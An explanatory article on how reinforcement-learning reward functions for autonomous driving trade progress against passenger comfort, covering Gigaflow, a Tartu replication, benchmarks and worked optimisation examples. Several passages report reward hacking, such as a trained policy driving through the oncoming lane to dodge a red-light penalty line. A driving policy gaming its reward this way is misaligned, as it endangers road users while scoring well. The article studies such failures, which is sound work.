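# Specifying rewards for autonomous driving: progress against passenger comfort

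## What is a driving reward function?

A driving reward function is a formula that scores a self-driving car's behaviour moment by moment. Engineers use it to train the car's software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts towards those that score well. Many of the choices it scores are routine. For example, a car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) when the traffic light ahead turns yellow can brake at once and stop gently, wait a moment and stop hard, or carry on.

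In a worked example from the University of Idaho's *Right of Way Change*, the last point from which a driver can stop comfortably is 184 feet (56 m) before the line, assuming one second to react and then braking at 10 feet per second squared (about 3.0 m/s²). A car that brakes without the one-second delay can stop from the same point at about 2.2 m/s². A car that keeps going reaches the line after 3.6 seconds, perhaps just as the light turns red. Traffic engineers call the stretch of road where a vehicle can neither stop comfortably nor clear the junction before the yellow ends the dilemma zone. *VISTA-DZ* (2026) traces this definition to 1960.

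Somebody has to choose what deceleration counts as comfortable. The Arizona Department of Transportation (2019) times its yellow lights for braking at 10 feet per second squared, but treats anything from 8 to 12 as usable. Individual drivers differ more than this range suggests. In *Investigating Personalized Driving Behaviors in Dilemma Zones* (2024), one driver seldom chose to stop from within 70 m of the line, while another was willing to stop from as close as 40 m.

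Automated cars have the same latitude. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 119 decisions by one automated car at yellow lights: 98 stops and 21 passes. The assessors counted stopping as normal if the car was at least 0.83 seconds of travel from the line, and driving through as normal if it was at most 4.8 seconds away, so either choice was acceptable between those limits. This car stopped whenever it was 1.93 seconds or more away. In 80 of the 98 stops, it began braking early enough that a deceleration below 1.0 m/s² would have been sufficient. A brisker car could have driven through some of those lights and also been counted as normal. Safety and the law rule out some choices, but choosing among the rest depends largely on how much time a gentler ride is worth.

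### Policy, reward and return

The policy is the rule that maps what the car observes to what it does with the steering, brakes and accelerator. It is usually a neural network. Simulators commonly cut driving into steps of a tenth of a second, and at every step the reward function takes in the situation, the action and the situation that follows, and produces a number. The sum of those numbers over a whole drive is the return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give it in the standard notation, with *s* for the state of the world, *a* for the action and *R* for the reward function:

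return = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … , up to the last step of the drive

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average total reward over all the drives that might occur. It uses no other standard of good driving. At the yellow light, stopping early brings a penalty for the time spent waiting and a small penalty for gentle braking. Stopping late brings about the same waiting penalty and a larger braking penalty. Carrying on avoids both but risks a penalty for crossing on red. Training reinforces the option with the highest expected total, whether or not anyone in the car would have chosen it.

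### What the score stands in for

Any such formula approximates a true reward, a score that would rank drives as the people concerned would rank them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that the designer's real preferences are too complex to codify exactly, so the software optimises a measurable approximation, called a proxy reward.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives "minimize passenger discomfort" as an example of an objective that designers typically cannot measure directly and must replace with something they can. A satisfaction score is one candidate, but Knox and colleagues point out that surveys rely on biased self-report and might be too disruptive after every ride. They wonder whether a passenger's later behaviour, such as using the same service again, would be more informative. Neither signal is available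 every tenth of a second, as the reward function requires, or in a simulator with no passengers. Acceleration is available in both cases, which is a large part of why designers use it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward misspecified when the best policy under the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy under the true reward. By this definition, a proxy can differ numerically from the true reward without being misspecified, as long as it still leads to the right driving. Misspecification can come from wrong weights, wrong measures or a missing term. It can lead to reward hacking, in which behaviour raises the proxy reward while making the true outcome worse. In their driving example, a reward for average speed, meant to improve traffic flow, could lead vehicles to block a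 motorway on-ramp.

According to Knox and colleagues, "the people concerned" include passengers, taxi and ride-sharing companies, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents and society at large, and the weight each deserves may vary with the region and its driving culture. Their interests conflict at the yellow light. The passenger may be late, or may be reading and prone to nausea. A driver following closely does not want the car to brake hard, but people waiting to cross want it to stop. The operator has another customer to collect, and the regulator does not want the car to run a red light.

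A dispute over Waymo's robotaxis shows the same conflict on real streets. In KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Katherine Bindley, the host described cars abruptly shifting lanes and taking illegal U-turns to get passengers where they were going. Waymo said it had changed the programming to make the vehicles "confidently assertive". Whatever part of the software changed, the passenger and the operator stand to gain time, while other road users bear much of the risk and inconvenience. The phrase "the true reward" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that they would all rank drives the same way.

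### Speed, acceleration and jerk

Most measurable stand-ins for comfort come from the car's motion. A passenger with closed eyes on a smooth, straight road can hardly feel speed, but does feel acceleration, the rate at which velocity changes, measured in metres per second squared (m/s²). Longitudinal acceleration acts along the direction of travel, and is positive when the car speeds up and negative when it brakes. Lateral acceleration acts across the direction of travel, in bends and lane changes. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) computes lateral acceleration as the car's speed multiplied by the rate at which its heading changes. On a bend of fixed radius, it therefore grows with the square of speed. A curve of 100 m radius produces 1.0 m/s² at 10 m/s (22 mph) and 2.25 m/s² at 15 m/s (34 mph).

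De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, cite a large study of everyday driving in which the 99th-percentile acceleration was 2.85 m/s², and their own recordings in The Hague gave 2.2 m/s². They also discuss an older survey of public transport that put the acceptable range for steady acceleration at roughly 1.1 to 1.5 m/s². Drivers brake much harder when they must. In *Stopping Sight Distance*, part of its road-design guidance, the Texas transport department (TxDOT) calculates how far ahead a driver needs to see an obstacle using a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², which about 90% of drivers exceed. Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025), in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, reported an average of about 6.7 m/s² in crashes and near-crashes recorded on American roads. A reward function has to cover both ordinary comfort and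 emergency braking, which differ by a factor of about four.

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed. A car that builds up to 3 m/s² of braking over one second has a jerk of 3 m/s³. If it reaches the same braking in a fifth of a second, the jerk is 15 m/s³, and the passenger's head tips forward. Reliable everyday figures are harder to find for jerk than for acceleration. De Winkel and colleagues quote a 99th percentile of 2.6 m/s³ from the same everyday-driving study, but warn that its analysts first smoothed the acceleration over a full second, which may have removed the short, sharp jerks that people would notice. A simulator's time step also affects the measured jerk. With steps of 0.1 s, a change in acceleration of 1 m/s² from one step to the next gives a jerk of 10 m/s³.

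### Adding up unlike things

The usual driving reward is a weighted sum. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms they found in the literature into four groups, which gives this general form:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × traffic rules

The progress term rewards speed, distance covered or reaching the goal. The comfort term normally penalizes harsh acceleration, braking, turning or jerk. The reward function in *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) is typical. It rewards velocity towards the goal and applies small penalties for jerk and lateral acceleration, a penalty that rises steeply as other vehicles get close, and a large penalty for moving near a red light's stop line.

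Metres of progress and metres per second cubed of jerk have no natural conversion, so the weights, *w*, set how much of one offsets the other. Suppose the progress term adds one point per metre and the comfort term subtracts half a point per m/s³ of jerk at each step. Then 2 m/s³ of jerk in one step cancels out one metre of progress, and a manoeuvre that gains more than a metre for that jerk raises the return, however uncomfortable it is. Doubling the comfort weight doubles the progress needed to offset the same jerk. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the ranking of drives unchanged. Shi and Knox express this geometrically by treating the weights as a vector whose direction matters but whose length does not, so four weights set only three independent ratios.

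A reward function without explicit weights still makes a trade-off between its terms. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed simply added the terms, which treats safety as equal to progress. Even then, the units affect the trade-off, because a progress term in kilometres per hour counts 3.6 times as much as the same term in metres per second. Omitting the comfort term gives comfort a weight of zero.

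Designers mostly set the numbers in a reward function by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their reward functions this way until the resulting policy looked satisfactory. Knox and colleagues suggest a more principled alternative, expressing every term in money. There is a precedent for deaths, since the US Department of Transportation already used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Comfort would need a comparable figure, perhaps based on what passengers would pay for a smoother ride.

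A driving reward can also multiply its terms instead of adding them. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), for instance, multiplies progress by a comfort factor rather than subtracting a comfort penalty. Most driving rewards still produce a single number, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) criticises them for this because combining the terms into one score loses their order of priority.

### Why the reward pays out along the way

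Passengers get most of the value of a trip when they arrive, so the most faithful progress term might be a single reward on arrival, which researchers call a sparse reward. But a twenty-minute drive contains 12,000 steps of a tenth of a second, and an untrained policy will almost never complete it. When a drive does succeed, the training algorithm must assign credit among the 12,000 actions. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, which makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward one minute ahead shrinks to about 0.25% of its value.

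Designers therefore add dense rewards, which give a reward or penalty at every step. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the common measures of progress were distance travelled and current speed. Adding rewards as hints towards good behaviour is called reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers they surveyed did it. Their examples include rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and for overtaking. Some forms of shaping are mathematically guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but Knox and colleagues found no discussion of such a guarantee for any of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail.

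*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists jerk penalties as dense rewards too, but they differ from rewards for progress. Discomfort happens at a particular moment, so a penalty at that moment can measure something the passenger cares about, assuming jerk is a fair measure of discomfort. A reward for each metre travelled is given before the passenger arrives, which may never happen. Knox and colleagues compare two ride services, one that always drops its passengers exactly halfway and another that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward for the fraction of the route covered gives both services the same expected score, but the researchers would certainly prefer the second for their own commutes.

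### Who can overrule the car

In a supervised car, a human driver sits at the wheel, watches the road and can step in. An override is any act by which the driver replaces the system's command, whether by using a pedal, turning the steering wheel or switching the system off. A takeover is an override that ends automated control. For example, if the car starts to brake for a yellow light and the driver presses the accelerator to get through, the driver has overridden the system. This is a takeover only if the system is designed to disengage in response.

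A takeover is also called a disengagement. Under California's reporting rules for test vehicles, as Knox and colleagues describe them, a disengagement is the deactivation of the autonomous mode, a safety driver taking control, or both. Official counts can therefore include cases where the system switched itself off and no human objected.

A robotaxi has no driver at the wheel, and its passengers mostly cannot override it. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a prototype in which a passenger can ask for fast driving, comfortable driving or an emergency stop, each with its own reward function, but the policy still makes the individual decisions. If a passenger dislikes how a robotaxi brakes for a yellow light, they can only complain afterwards or book with another company next time, whereas the driver of a supervised car can correct the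 braking on the spot.

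## How do recent driving policies score progress and comfort?

Older driving rewards often ignored comfort. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues listed nine publications whose reward functions left it out, six that penalized strong acceleration or braking, and three that penalized jerk. Progress terms varied more. Some rewarded only reaching the goal, some added a small penalty for every time step, and some penalized deviations from a target speed, typically the speed limit. Terms that rewarded speed or distance alone could also reward a car for driving away from its destination.

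The main rewards of 2025 and 2026 all include comfort, and several of them are variations on a single formula.

### Gigaflow's reward, term by term

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. The simulator, Gigaflow, uses self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles and the policy learns from the experience of every copy. Four terms of the reward relate to progress and comfort.

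- **Goal:** 1 point for reaching a waypoint or the final destination. At the destination the car must also have slowed to below 3 m/s.
- **Velocity:** 0.0025 points per second while the car moves faster than 2.5 m/s. The simulator multiplies this by the cosine of the angle between the car and its lane, with a floor of zero, so driving the wrong way earns nothing.
- **Time:** a penalty of 0.000025 points per second while the car is moving or accelerating.
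- **Comfort:** a penalty at every time step for each of three limits the car breaks. The limits are 3 m/s² of longitudinal acceleration, 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, and 5 m/s³ of jerk in either direction.

Other terms cover collisions, leaving the road, red lights, reversing and position in the lane. The size of the comfort penalty varied between 0 and 0.1 during training and was set to 0.05 for long test drives.

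The velocity term gives the same reward per second at 3 m/s as at 20 m/s, so despite its name it does not reward driving faster. Over a kilometre, a car travelling at 5 m/s receives 0.5 points from it and a car travelling at 20 m/s only 0.125, because the slower car takes four times as long. The researchers included the term to encourage forward movement and steer cars away from traffic jams, and found that it sped up the early stages of training.

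The incentive to hurry comes mostly from the goal bonus. Training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.999 per 0.3 s step, so arriving one second later reduces the goal bonus by about 0.0033 points. The extra second earns at most 0.0025 points in velocity reward, so arriving sooner scores higher. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues recognized this "impatient nature of discounted reward maximization" and limited red lights in the simulator to 10 seconds, so that a policy with a substantial red-light penalty would never gain by running a red light. They also switched off the time penalty for stationary cars, which made the policy more likely to wait.

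Comfort penalties are large compared with the rewards for progress. At a weight of 0.05, breaking one comfort limit for one step cancels 20 seconds of velocity reward, and is penalized as much as reaching one goal about 15 seconds late. Twenty such breaches cancel the reward for reaching a goal. At the test settings, a collision at 10 m/s carries a penalty of 4 points, equal to 80 breaches.

The policy can choose only four longitudinal jerks, −15, −4, 0 and 4 m/s³. Only the first exceeds the limit of 5 m/s³, so in the longitudinal direction the jerk penalty applies only to emergency braking. One step at −15 m/s³ takes a car from steady speed to about 4.5 m/s² of braking, which also breaks the acceleration limit and incurs a penalty of 0.1 points. Anything gentler goes unpenalized until acceleration passes 3 m/s², just above the 99th percentile of everyday driving that de Winkel and colleagues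 cite. A policy therefore gets the same comfort reward for braking at 1 m/s² as at 2.9 m/s².

### One policy with adjustable weights

Gigaflow's comfort weight varies because it uses reward conditioning, which trains one policy under many weight settings and gives it the weights as an input. The simulator draws random weights for each vehicle at the start of each episode. The policy learns to take risks when the collision weight is low and to drive smoothly when the comfort weight is high. Each copy of the policy receives only its own vehicle's weights, so it has to handle neighbouring vehicles without advance information about their driving style.

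After training, an engineer can change the car's style by changing the input, without retraining. Rewards are no longer computed at that point, so a comfort weight of 0.05 selects the behaviour that the policy learned when its reward used that weight.

In its appendices, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* describes a test of how the policy's 12 conditioning parameters affect its driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random settings, ran each through recorded traffic scenarios and grouped the resulting trajectories. The comfort weight ranked fourth in explaining the differences between trajectories, behind the car's preferred offset from the lane centre, how close it had to get to a goal, and the weight on lane centring. With a comfort weight near zero, the policy turned more aggressively to stay in its lane and collect the centring reward. The effect of the comfort weight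 therefore depends on which other rewards the car can collect by driving harshly. The analysis did not report how much acceleration or jerk changed with the weight.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) built Gigapixel, a successor to Gigaflow. A teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning from simplified data about roads and vehicles. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using simulated images, and is finally adapted to images from real cameras. Only the teacher is trained on the reward, which keeps Gigaflow's comfort limits and flat velocity term. The velocity weight can now also be adjusted, between 0 and 0.005, so an engineer could in principle change the reward for movement and the penalty for discomfort separately.

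After training, Rowe and colleagues fixed the inputs at what they call a "careful-driver" setting. It uses 0.05 for comfort, the top of the training range, and 0.0025 for velocity, the middle of its range. They also added a speeding penalty, whose weight ranged from 0 to 1 in training but is zero in the careful-driver setting. The penalty's speed limit is the highest speed the human driver reached in the same recording, plus a tolerance of up to 5 m/s, rather than the legal limit.

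Both systems' simulators multiply the velocity reward, but not the comfort penalty, by the length of the time step. A second of harsh braking therefore incurs the penalty three or four times with steps of 0.3 s, and would incur it ten times with steps of 0.1 s. An engineer who copied the weight of 0.05 into a simulator with the shorter steps would unintentionally triple the penalty for each second of discomfort. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses the same three limits with a maximum weight of 0.0333. This is a third of Gigaflow's maximum, which is the correction that a change from 0.3 s to 0.1 s would require.

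### An attempt to repeat Gigaflow in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, set out to build a similar system for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map with 436 km of the city's lanes. Each episode puts 32 vehicles in a 200 m by 200 m area and gives each up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart at the speed limit.

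The reward gives 0.25 points for each waypoint and 0.00025 points for each 0.1 s step at 2.5 m/s or more. The comfort penalty applies to any step in which longitudinal or lateral acceleration exceeds 3 m/s², but jerk is not penalized. At the highest comfort weight, each harsh step subtracts 0.01 points, which cancels the reward for 40 steps of movement. One waypoint offsets 25 harsh steps, or 2.5 seconds of harsh driving. Running a red light subtracts up to 1 point, equal to four waypoints, and a collision at 10 m/s subtracts up to 2.

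As in Gigaflow, the reward for movement matters less than it seems, because a car that keeps to the speed limit earns 20 times as much from waypoints. It passes one about every five seconds, which earns it 0.05 points per second.

| | Gigaflow | Gigapixel teacher | Tartu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step in training | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Reward for moving | 0.0025 per second | 0.0025 per second | 0.0025 per second |
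| Reward for a waypoint or goal | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Acceleration limit | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 5 m/s³ | none |
| Comfort weight in training | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Comfort weight after training | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Cost of one second of braking above 3 m/s² | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Movement needed to earn that back | 67 s | 67 s | 40 s |

(The costs in the last two rows are for the acceleration limit only, at the weights used after training.)

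The Tartu policy chooses among accelerations of 0, ±1.33, ±2.67 and ±4 m/s². On a straight road, the comfort term penalizes only ±4 m/s², the hardest braking and acceleration available, because the other settings stay below 3 m/s². Without a jerk penalty, the car could switch from accelerating at 2.67 m/s² to braking at 2.67 m/s² in a single step, a jerk of about 53 m/s³, and incur no comfort penalty.

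Sisask and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network and tested both in the CARLA driving simulator with nearly every reward weight at its maximum. This may have been a hard test of reward conditioning, because random draws seldom put all the weights near the top of their ranges at once. On CARLA's standard test routes, the better-studied network, a Transformer, completed 84% of the distance but had a driving score of 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The Transformer left its route in 45% of scenarios and became stuck in 17%.

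Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of its red-light violations and estimated that 84% came from a difference in definitions. In these cases the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator did not. The other 16% were reward hacking. The training simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction and penalizes cars for touching it. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to use that lane to drive around the line and through the junction. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. As far as they could tell, they had modelled traffic lights much as Gigaflow did, and they do not explain why Gigaflow's policy committed so few violations.

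Stop signs were a simpler failure, because the reward did not mention them. Of 117 violations, 62% happened when the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24% it stopped to give way, but before or after the sign, and in 14% it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. (The researchers had left out the penalty on purpose. Their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu.)

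The policy also seems to have driven fast. In Waymax, a simulator based on recordings from Waymo's cars, the Transformer covered 20% more distance than the human drivers had in the same scenarios, and the other network covered 37% more. Gigaflow's policy covered 7% more. The Tartu reward has no penalty for speeding. In early experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds that would be impossible on a real road, so the team limited the tyres' grip in the simulator to between about 7 and 13 m/s², which is still well above what a passenger would find comfortable.

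Sisask and colleagues conclude that reward conditioning produced the variety of driving they intended. They tested this for three inputs:

- Vehicles with a low off-road weight left the road more often, but above a weight of 0.25 a further increase made no difference.
- Pairs of vehicles that both had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs and 8% of collisions.
- Vehicles drove close to whatever offset from the lane centre their input specified.

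The plots do not include the comfort weight, and neither the CARLA nor the Waymax results include acceleration or jerk as a measure of comfort. It is therefore unclear whether raising the comfort weight made the cars drive more smoothly. The effect could have levelled off, as it did for the off-road weight, because a car that already stays below 3 m/s² cannot reduce its penalty further.

### Charging for every jerk

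*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) penalises discomfort without a threshold, in proportion to the absolute change in acceleration and to the change in steering angle. Unlike Gigaflow's, its progress term rises linearly with speed, from −1 at the lowest speed the task allows to +1 at the highest.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, the prototype that lets a passenger ask for fast or comfortable driving, squares the jerk instead. Suppose a car needs to reach 3 m/s² of braking and makes one decision per second, as the prototype does. It can brake fully at once, a jerk of 3 m/s³, or build up over three steps of 1 m/s³ each. Gigaflow's jerk limit would penalise neither. A penalty on absolute jerk adds up to 3 units either way. A squared penalty adds up to 9 units for braking at once and 3 for building up gradually, so only the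 squared penalty favours the gradual start.

Penalizing squared jerk also has drawbacks. A car that brakes at a constant 3 m/s² for several seconds has no jerk and so receives no penalty, although it would be at Gigaflow's limit the whole time. The penalty also grows quickly with jerk. The prototype deducts 10 points for running a red light and 16 for going from accelerating at 1 m/s² to braking at 3 m/s² in one step. Taken alone, those numbers would make a late hard stop worse than running the light. The penalty for a collision is 50 points, more than for any single jerk within the prototype's range of commands.

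In fast mode, driving at the speed limit earns 3 points per step, and there is no jerk penalty. In comfort mode, driving at the limit earns 1.5 points, and the penalty for a jerk of about 1.2 m/s³ cancels that reward. Comfort mode also halves the reward for keeping a typical human following distance. Each mode has a separately trained policy, so the passenger gets two fixed driving styles. With reward conditioning, a single policy would also allow styles in between.

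The developers tested both policies in 25 simulated drives, on a road with one lane in each direction, two sets of traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing. Fast mode averaged 4.51 m/s and comfort mode 4.40 m/s, a difference of about 2.5%. Comfort mode kept an average gap of 6.4 seconds to the car in front, compared with 3.0 seconds in fast mode, and neither policy had a collision. Comfort mode seems to lose little time, though traffic and red lights kept both policies slow, which left less room for a difference. The gain in passenger comfort is harder to judge, because the developers report an average jerk of 0.205 m/s³ for comfort mode but give no figure for fast mode, only speed curves that look rougher. They also changed three parts of the reward together, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from the jerk penalty.

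The prototype's first reward penalized the car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light. The car stopped too early when this distance was long, and when it was short, the car learned to break the red-light rule without being penalized. The developers replaced the threshold with an imaginary stationary car at the stop line, which the policy approaches as it would any other vehicle.

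### Multiplying comfort by everything else

All the rewards so far subtract a comfort penalty. *Beyond Policy Support* instead multiplies progress by a comfort factor, which never falls below 0.5, while the factors for safety, speed and lane position can fall to 0.1. The harshest possible ride therefore halves the reward for progress, so a harsh manoeuvre is still worthwhile if it more than doubles progress. The reward counts no progress beyond what the speed limit allows, so speeding cannot make up for the lost comfort.

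A subtracted penalty for a jolt lowers the reward by the same amount at any speed, but a multiplied penalty lowers it less when the car is moving slowly, because there is less progress to scale down. A car that jerks at the end of a stop at a traffic light therefore loses almost no reward, even though passengers might well notice the jerk.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, multiplies six scores between 0 and 1 at each step, covering safety, compliance with rules, and comfort. It rewards progress separately, with a single bonus for reaching the goal. A drive of 110 steps with perfect scores earns 1 point on top of that bonus. If any of the six scores is zero in a step, the car earns nothing from any of them in that step, so good safety scores cannot make up for a very rough ride. Other designs go further and treat comfort as a hard limit.

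### How benchmarks score the same trade-off

Researchers compare policies on public benchmarks, which have their own scoring formulas. nuPlan uses scenarios from human driving recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its overall score, from 0 to 100, combines comfort and progress towards the goal with measures of collisions, time to collision, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping to the speed limit.

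CARLA and nuPlan define good driving differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan ignores red-light violations, penalizes hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can improve a policy's score. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. At the yellow light, the two benchmarks could rank the same pair of decisions in opposite orders.

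Gigaflow's policy scored 93.6 for progress and 96.4 for comfort on Val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenarios. PDM-Hybrid, one of the strongest earlier systems, scored 90.2 and 94.8. A better policy can evidently improve both scores at once, for instance by anticipating traffic and braking less. The weights on progress and comfort matter most once a policy can no longer improve both together. The researchers used Val14 because nuPlan's official online leaderboard was no longer accessible.

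NAVSIM, a related benchmark now in its second version, scores a simulated car as it follows its planned path without revising it, among other vehicles that drive by programmed rules. In the formula Rowe and colleagues describe, collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and traffic-light violations each reduce the score to zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two separate comfort scores, so a planner can make up for some discomfort with progress. HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings, instead averages comfort with time to collision and multiplies the result by the share of the route completed, so a car that covers half its route loses half its score, however smooth the ride.

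Policies now score higher than human drivers on some of these measures. Xiaomi's camera-based planner, which learned from a reinforcement-learning policy without copying human trajectories, scored 95.3 on the first version of NAVSIM, where human drivers' trajectories scored 94.8. It scored 57.1 on the hard test set of the second version, which *DriveZero* reports as the best result so far. These scores are calculated with a formula and include no passenger ratings.

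## How do the weights determine speed and braking?

Nobody can work out by hand how hard a car will brake after training on one of these published rewards, because the answer depends on the traffic, the road and every other term. A much simpler trip has an exact solution. A car starts from rest, travels a distance D along a straight, empty road with no speed limit, and stops. The reward function penalizes time and the square of acceleration, so the best policy minimizes

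total penalty = w_T × T + w_a × ∫a² dt

where T is the trip time, a is the acceleration and the integral adds up a² over the whole trip.

### The gentlest drive in a given time

Suppose first that T is fixed. The car ends at rest, so ∫a dt = 0. Any speed it gains at time t carries it forward for the remaining T − t seconds, so ∫(T − t) a dt = D. Subtracting T/2 times the first equation from the second gives ∫(T/2 − t) a dt = D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this integral is at most the product of the integrals of the two squares:

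D² ≤ ∫(T/2 − t)² dt × ∫a² dt = (T³/12) × ∫a² dt

The integral of squared acceleration is therefore at least 12D²/T³. The car achieves this minimum when its acceleration falls linearly from 6D/T² at the start, through zero at the halfway point, to −6D/T² at the end. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, derives the same solution by a more general method and notes that doubling the time available divides the minimum by eight.

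### Choosing the trip time

With the gentlest drive for each T, the total penalty is w_T × T + 12 × w_a × D²/T³. Setting its derivative to zero gives w_T = 36 × w_a × D²/T⁴, and substituting this into the peak acceleration of 6D/T² gives

peak acceleration = √(w_T/w_a)

best trip time = √(6D / peak acceleration)

For a trip of 150 m, a ratio w_T/w_a of 4 produces a peak acceleration of 2 m/s² and a trip time of 21.2 seconds, while a ratio of 1 produces 1 m/s² and 30 seconds. Halving the peak acceleration therefore requires dividing the ratio by four. Only doubling the comfort weight would lower the peak from 2 to 1.4 m/s² and add four seconds to the trip.

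Distance does not appear in the formula for peak acceleration. At a ratio of 4, the car pulls away at 2 m/s² whether it is going 150 m or 600 m. The longer trip takes only twice as long, because the car reaches twice the speed, 21.2 m/s instead of 10.6 m/s. A speed limit would cap that speed but leave the peak acceleration alone: the car would still pull away at 2 m/s², ease off as it approached the limit, cruise, and then brake in the same pattern reversed. (For trips of fixed duration, *Closed-Form Characterization of Constrained Double-Integrator Optimal Control* (2026) analyses the drives that limits on speed and acceleration can produce.)

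Trip time is even less sensitive to the weights than acceleration is. In an example from *Model Based Reinforcement Learning with Final Time Horizon Optimization* (2015), an object covers one unit of distance and does not have to stop at the end. Raising the acceleration weight a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10, made the trip only 3.2 times as long, increasing it from 0.819 to 2.590 units of time.

This may partly explain why *Driving is a Game* (2025) found that changing the reward weights had only a minor effect on a planner's benchmark score, while removing whole terms, especially progress, lowered it noticeably. But a benchmark score can also stay level while the ride changes. For example, going from a peak of 2 m/s² to 1 m/s² might hardly affect the score if both count as comfortable.

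The ratio w_T/w_a is in m²/s⁴, so its value depends on the unit of length. An engineer who switched from metres to feet and kept a ratio of 4 would get a peak acceleration of 2 feet per second squared, or 0.6 m/s². Gulati, Jhurani and Kuipers (2013) warn of this problem in *A Nonlinear Constrained Optimization Framework for Comfortable and Customizable Motion Planning*, which describes a planner for robotic wheelchairs and cars. They calculate a base weight from the length of the trip and the maximum speed, then let each user multiply it by a number without units to suit their taste.

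### The jolt at each end

The drive that minimizes squared acceleration is flawed because its acceleration jumps from zero to 2 m/s² as the car sets off, and from −2 m/s² to zero as it stops. The jerk is only 0.19 m/s³ between those moments but unbounded at the two jumps, where a simulator with steps of 0.1 s would record 20 m/s³. The total penalty does not count these jumps.

*Robust Model-Free Control Framework with Safety Constraints* (2024), a paper on electric actuators, describes the same abrupt jerks when position follows a cubic curve, as it does here. Its remedy is a fifth-order curve, the simplest polynomial that lets the designer set the acceleration at both ends. Gulati and colleagues use a fifth-order curve that minimizes the integral of squared jerk. Over the same 150 m and 21.2 seconds, its acceleration peaks at 1.92 m/s² and its jerk at 0.94 m/s³.

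Both peaks are lower than before, but the squared-acceleration penalty is 43% higher. The car covers less distance during its gradual start, so it has to reach a higher speed, 13.3 m/s, to arrive on time. Training a policy on squared acceleration alone would therefore discourage the smoother drive.

Penalizing squared jerk instead of squared acceleration fixes the jolts. The best trip time that Gulati and colleagues derive implies that peak jerk is the square root of the ratio of the time weight to the jerk weight, whatever the distance. But peak acceleration now grows with the cube root of distance, so a trip of eight times the distance has twice the peak acceleration. Gulati and colleagues impose separate limits on acceleration to keep it comfortable.

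### Driving at the threshold

Gigaflow and its successors penalize acceleration only above 3 m/s². Suppose a fixed penalty for every second above that threshold replaces the squared penalty in the simple trip. If the penalty is large enough, the car never exceeds 3 m/s², but it gains nothing by staying further below. The best drive accelerates at exactly 3 m/s² for the first half of the trip and brakes at the same rate for the second. Lee's formulas for this pattern, known as bang-bang control, give a trip time of 2√(D/a), or 14.1 seconds, and a top speed of √(Da), or 21.2 m/s (47 mph).

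| Drive over 150 m | Trip time | Peak acceleration | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared acceleration, ratio 1 | 30.0 s | 1.00 m/s² | 7.5 m/s |
| Squared acceleration, ratio 4 | 21.2 s | 2.00 m/s² | 10.6 m/s |
| Minimum jerk over the same time | 21.2 s | 1.92 m/s² | 13.3 m/s |
| Large penalty above 3 m/s² | 14.1 s | 3.00 m/s² | 21.2 m/s |

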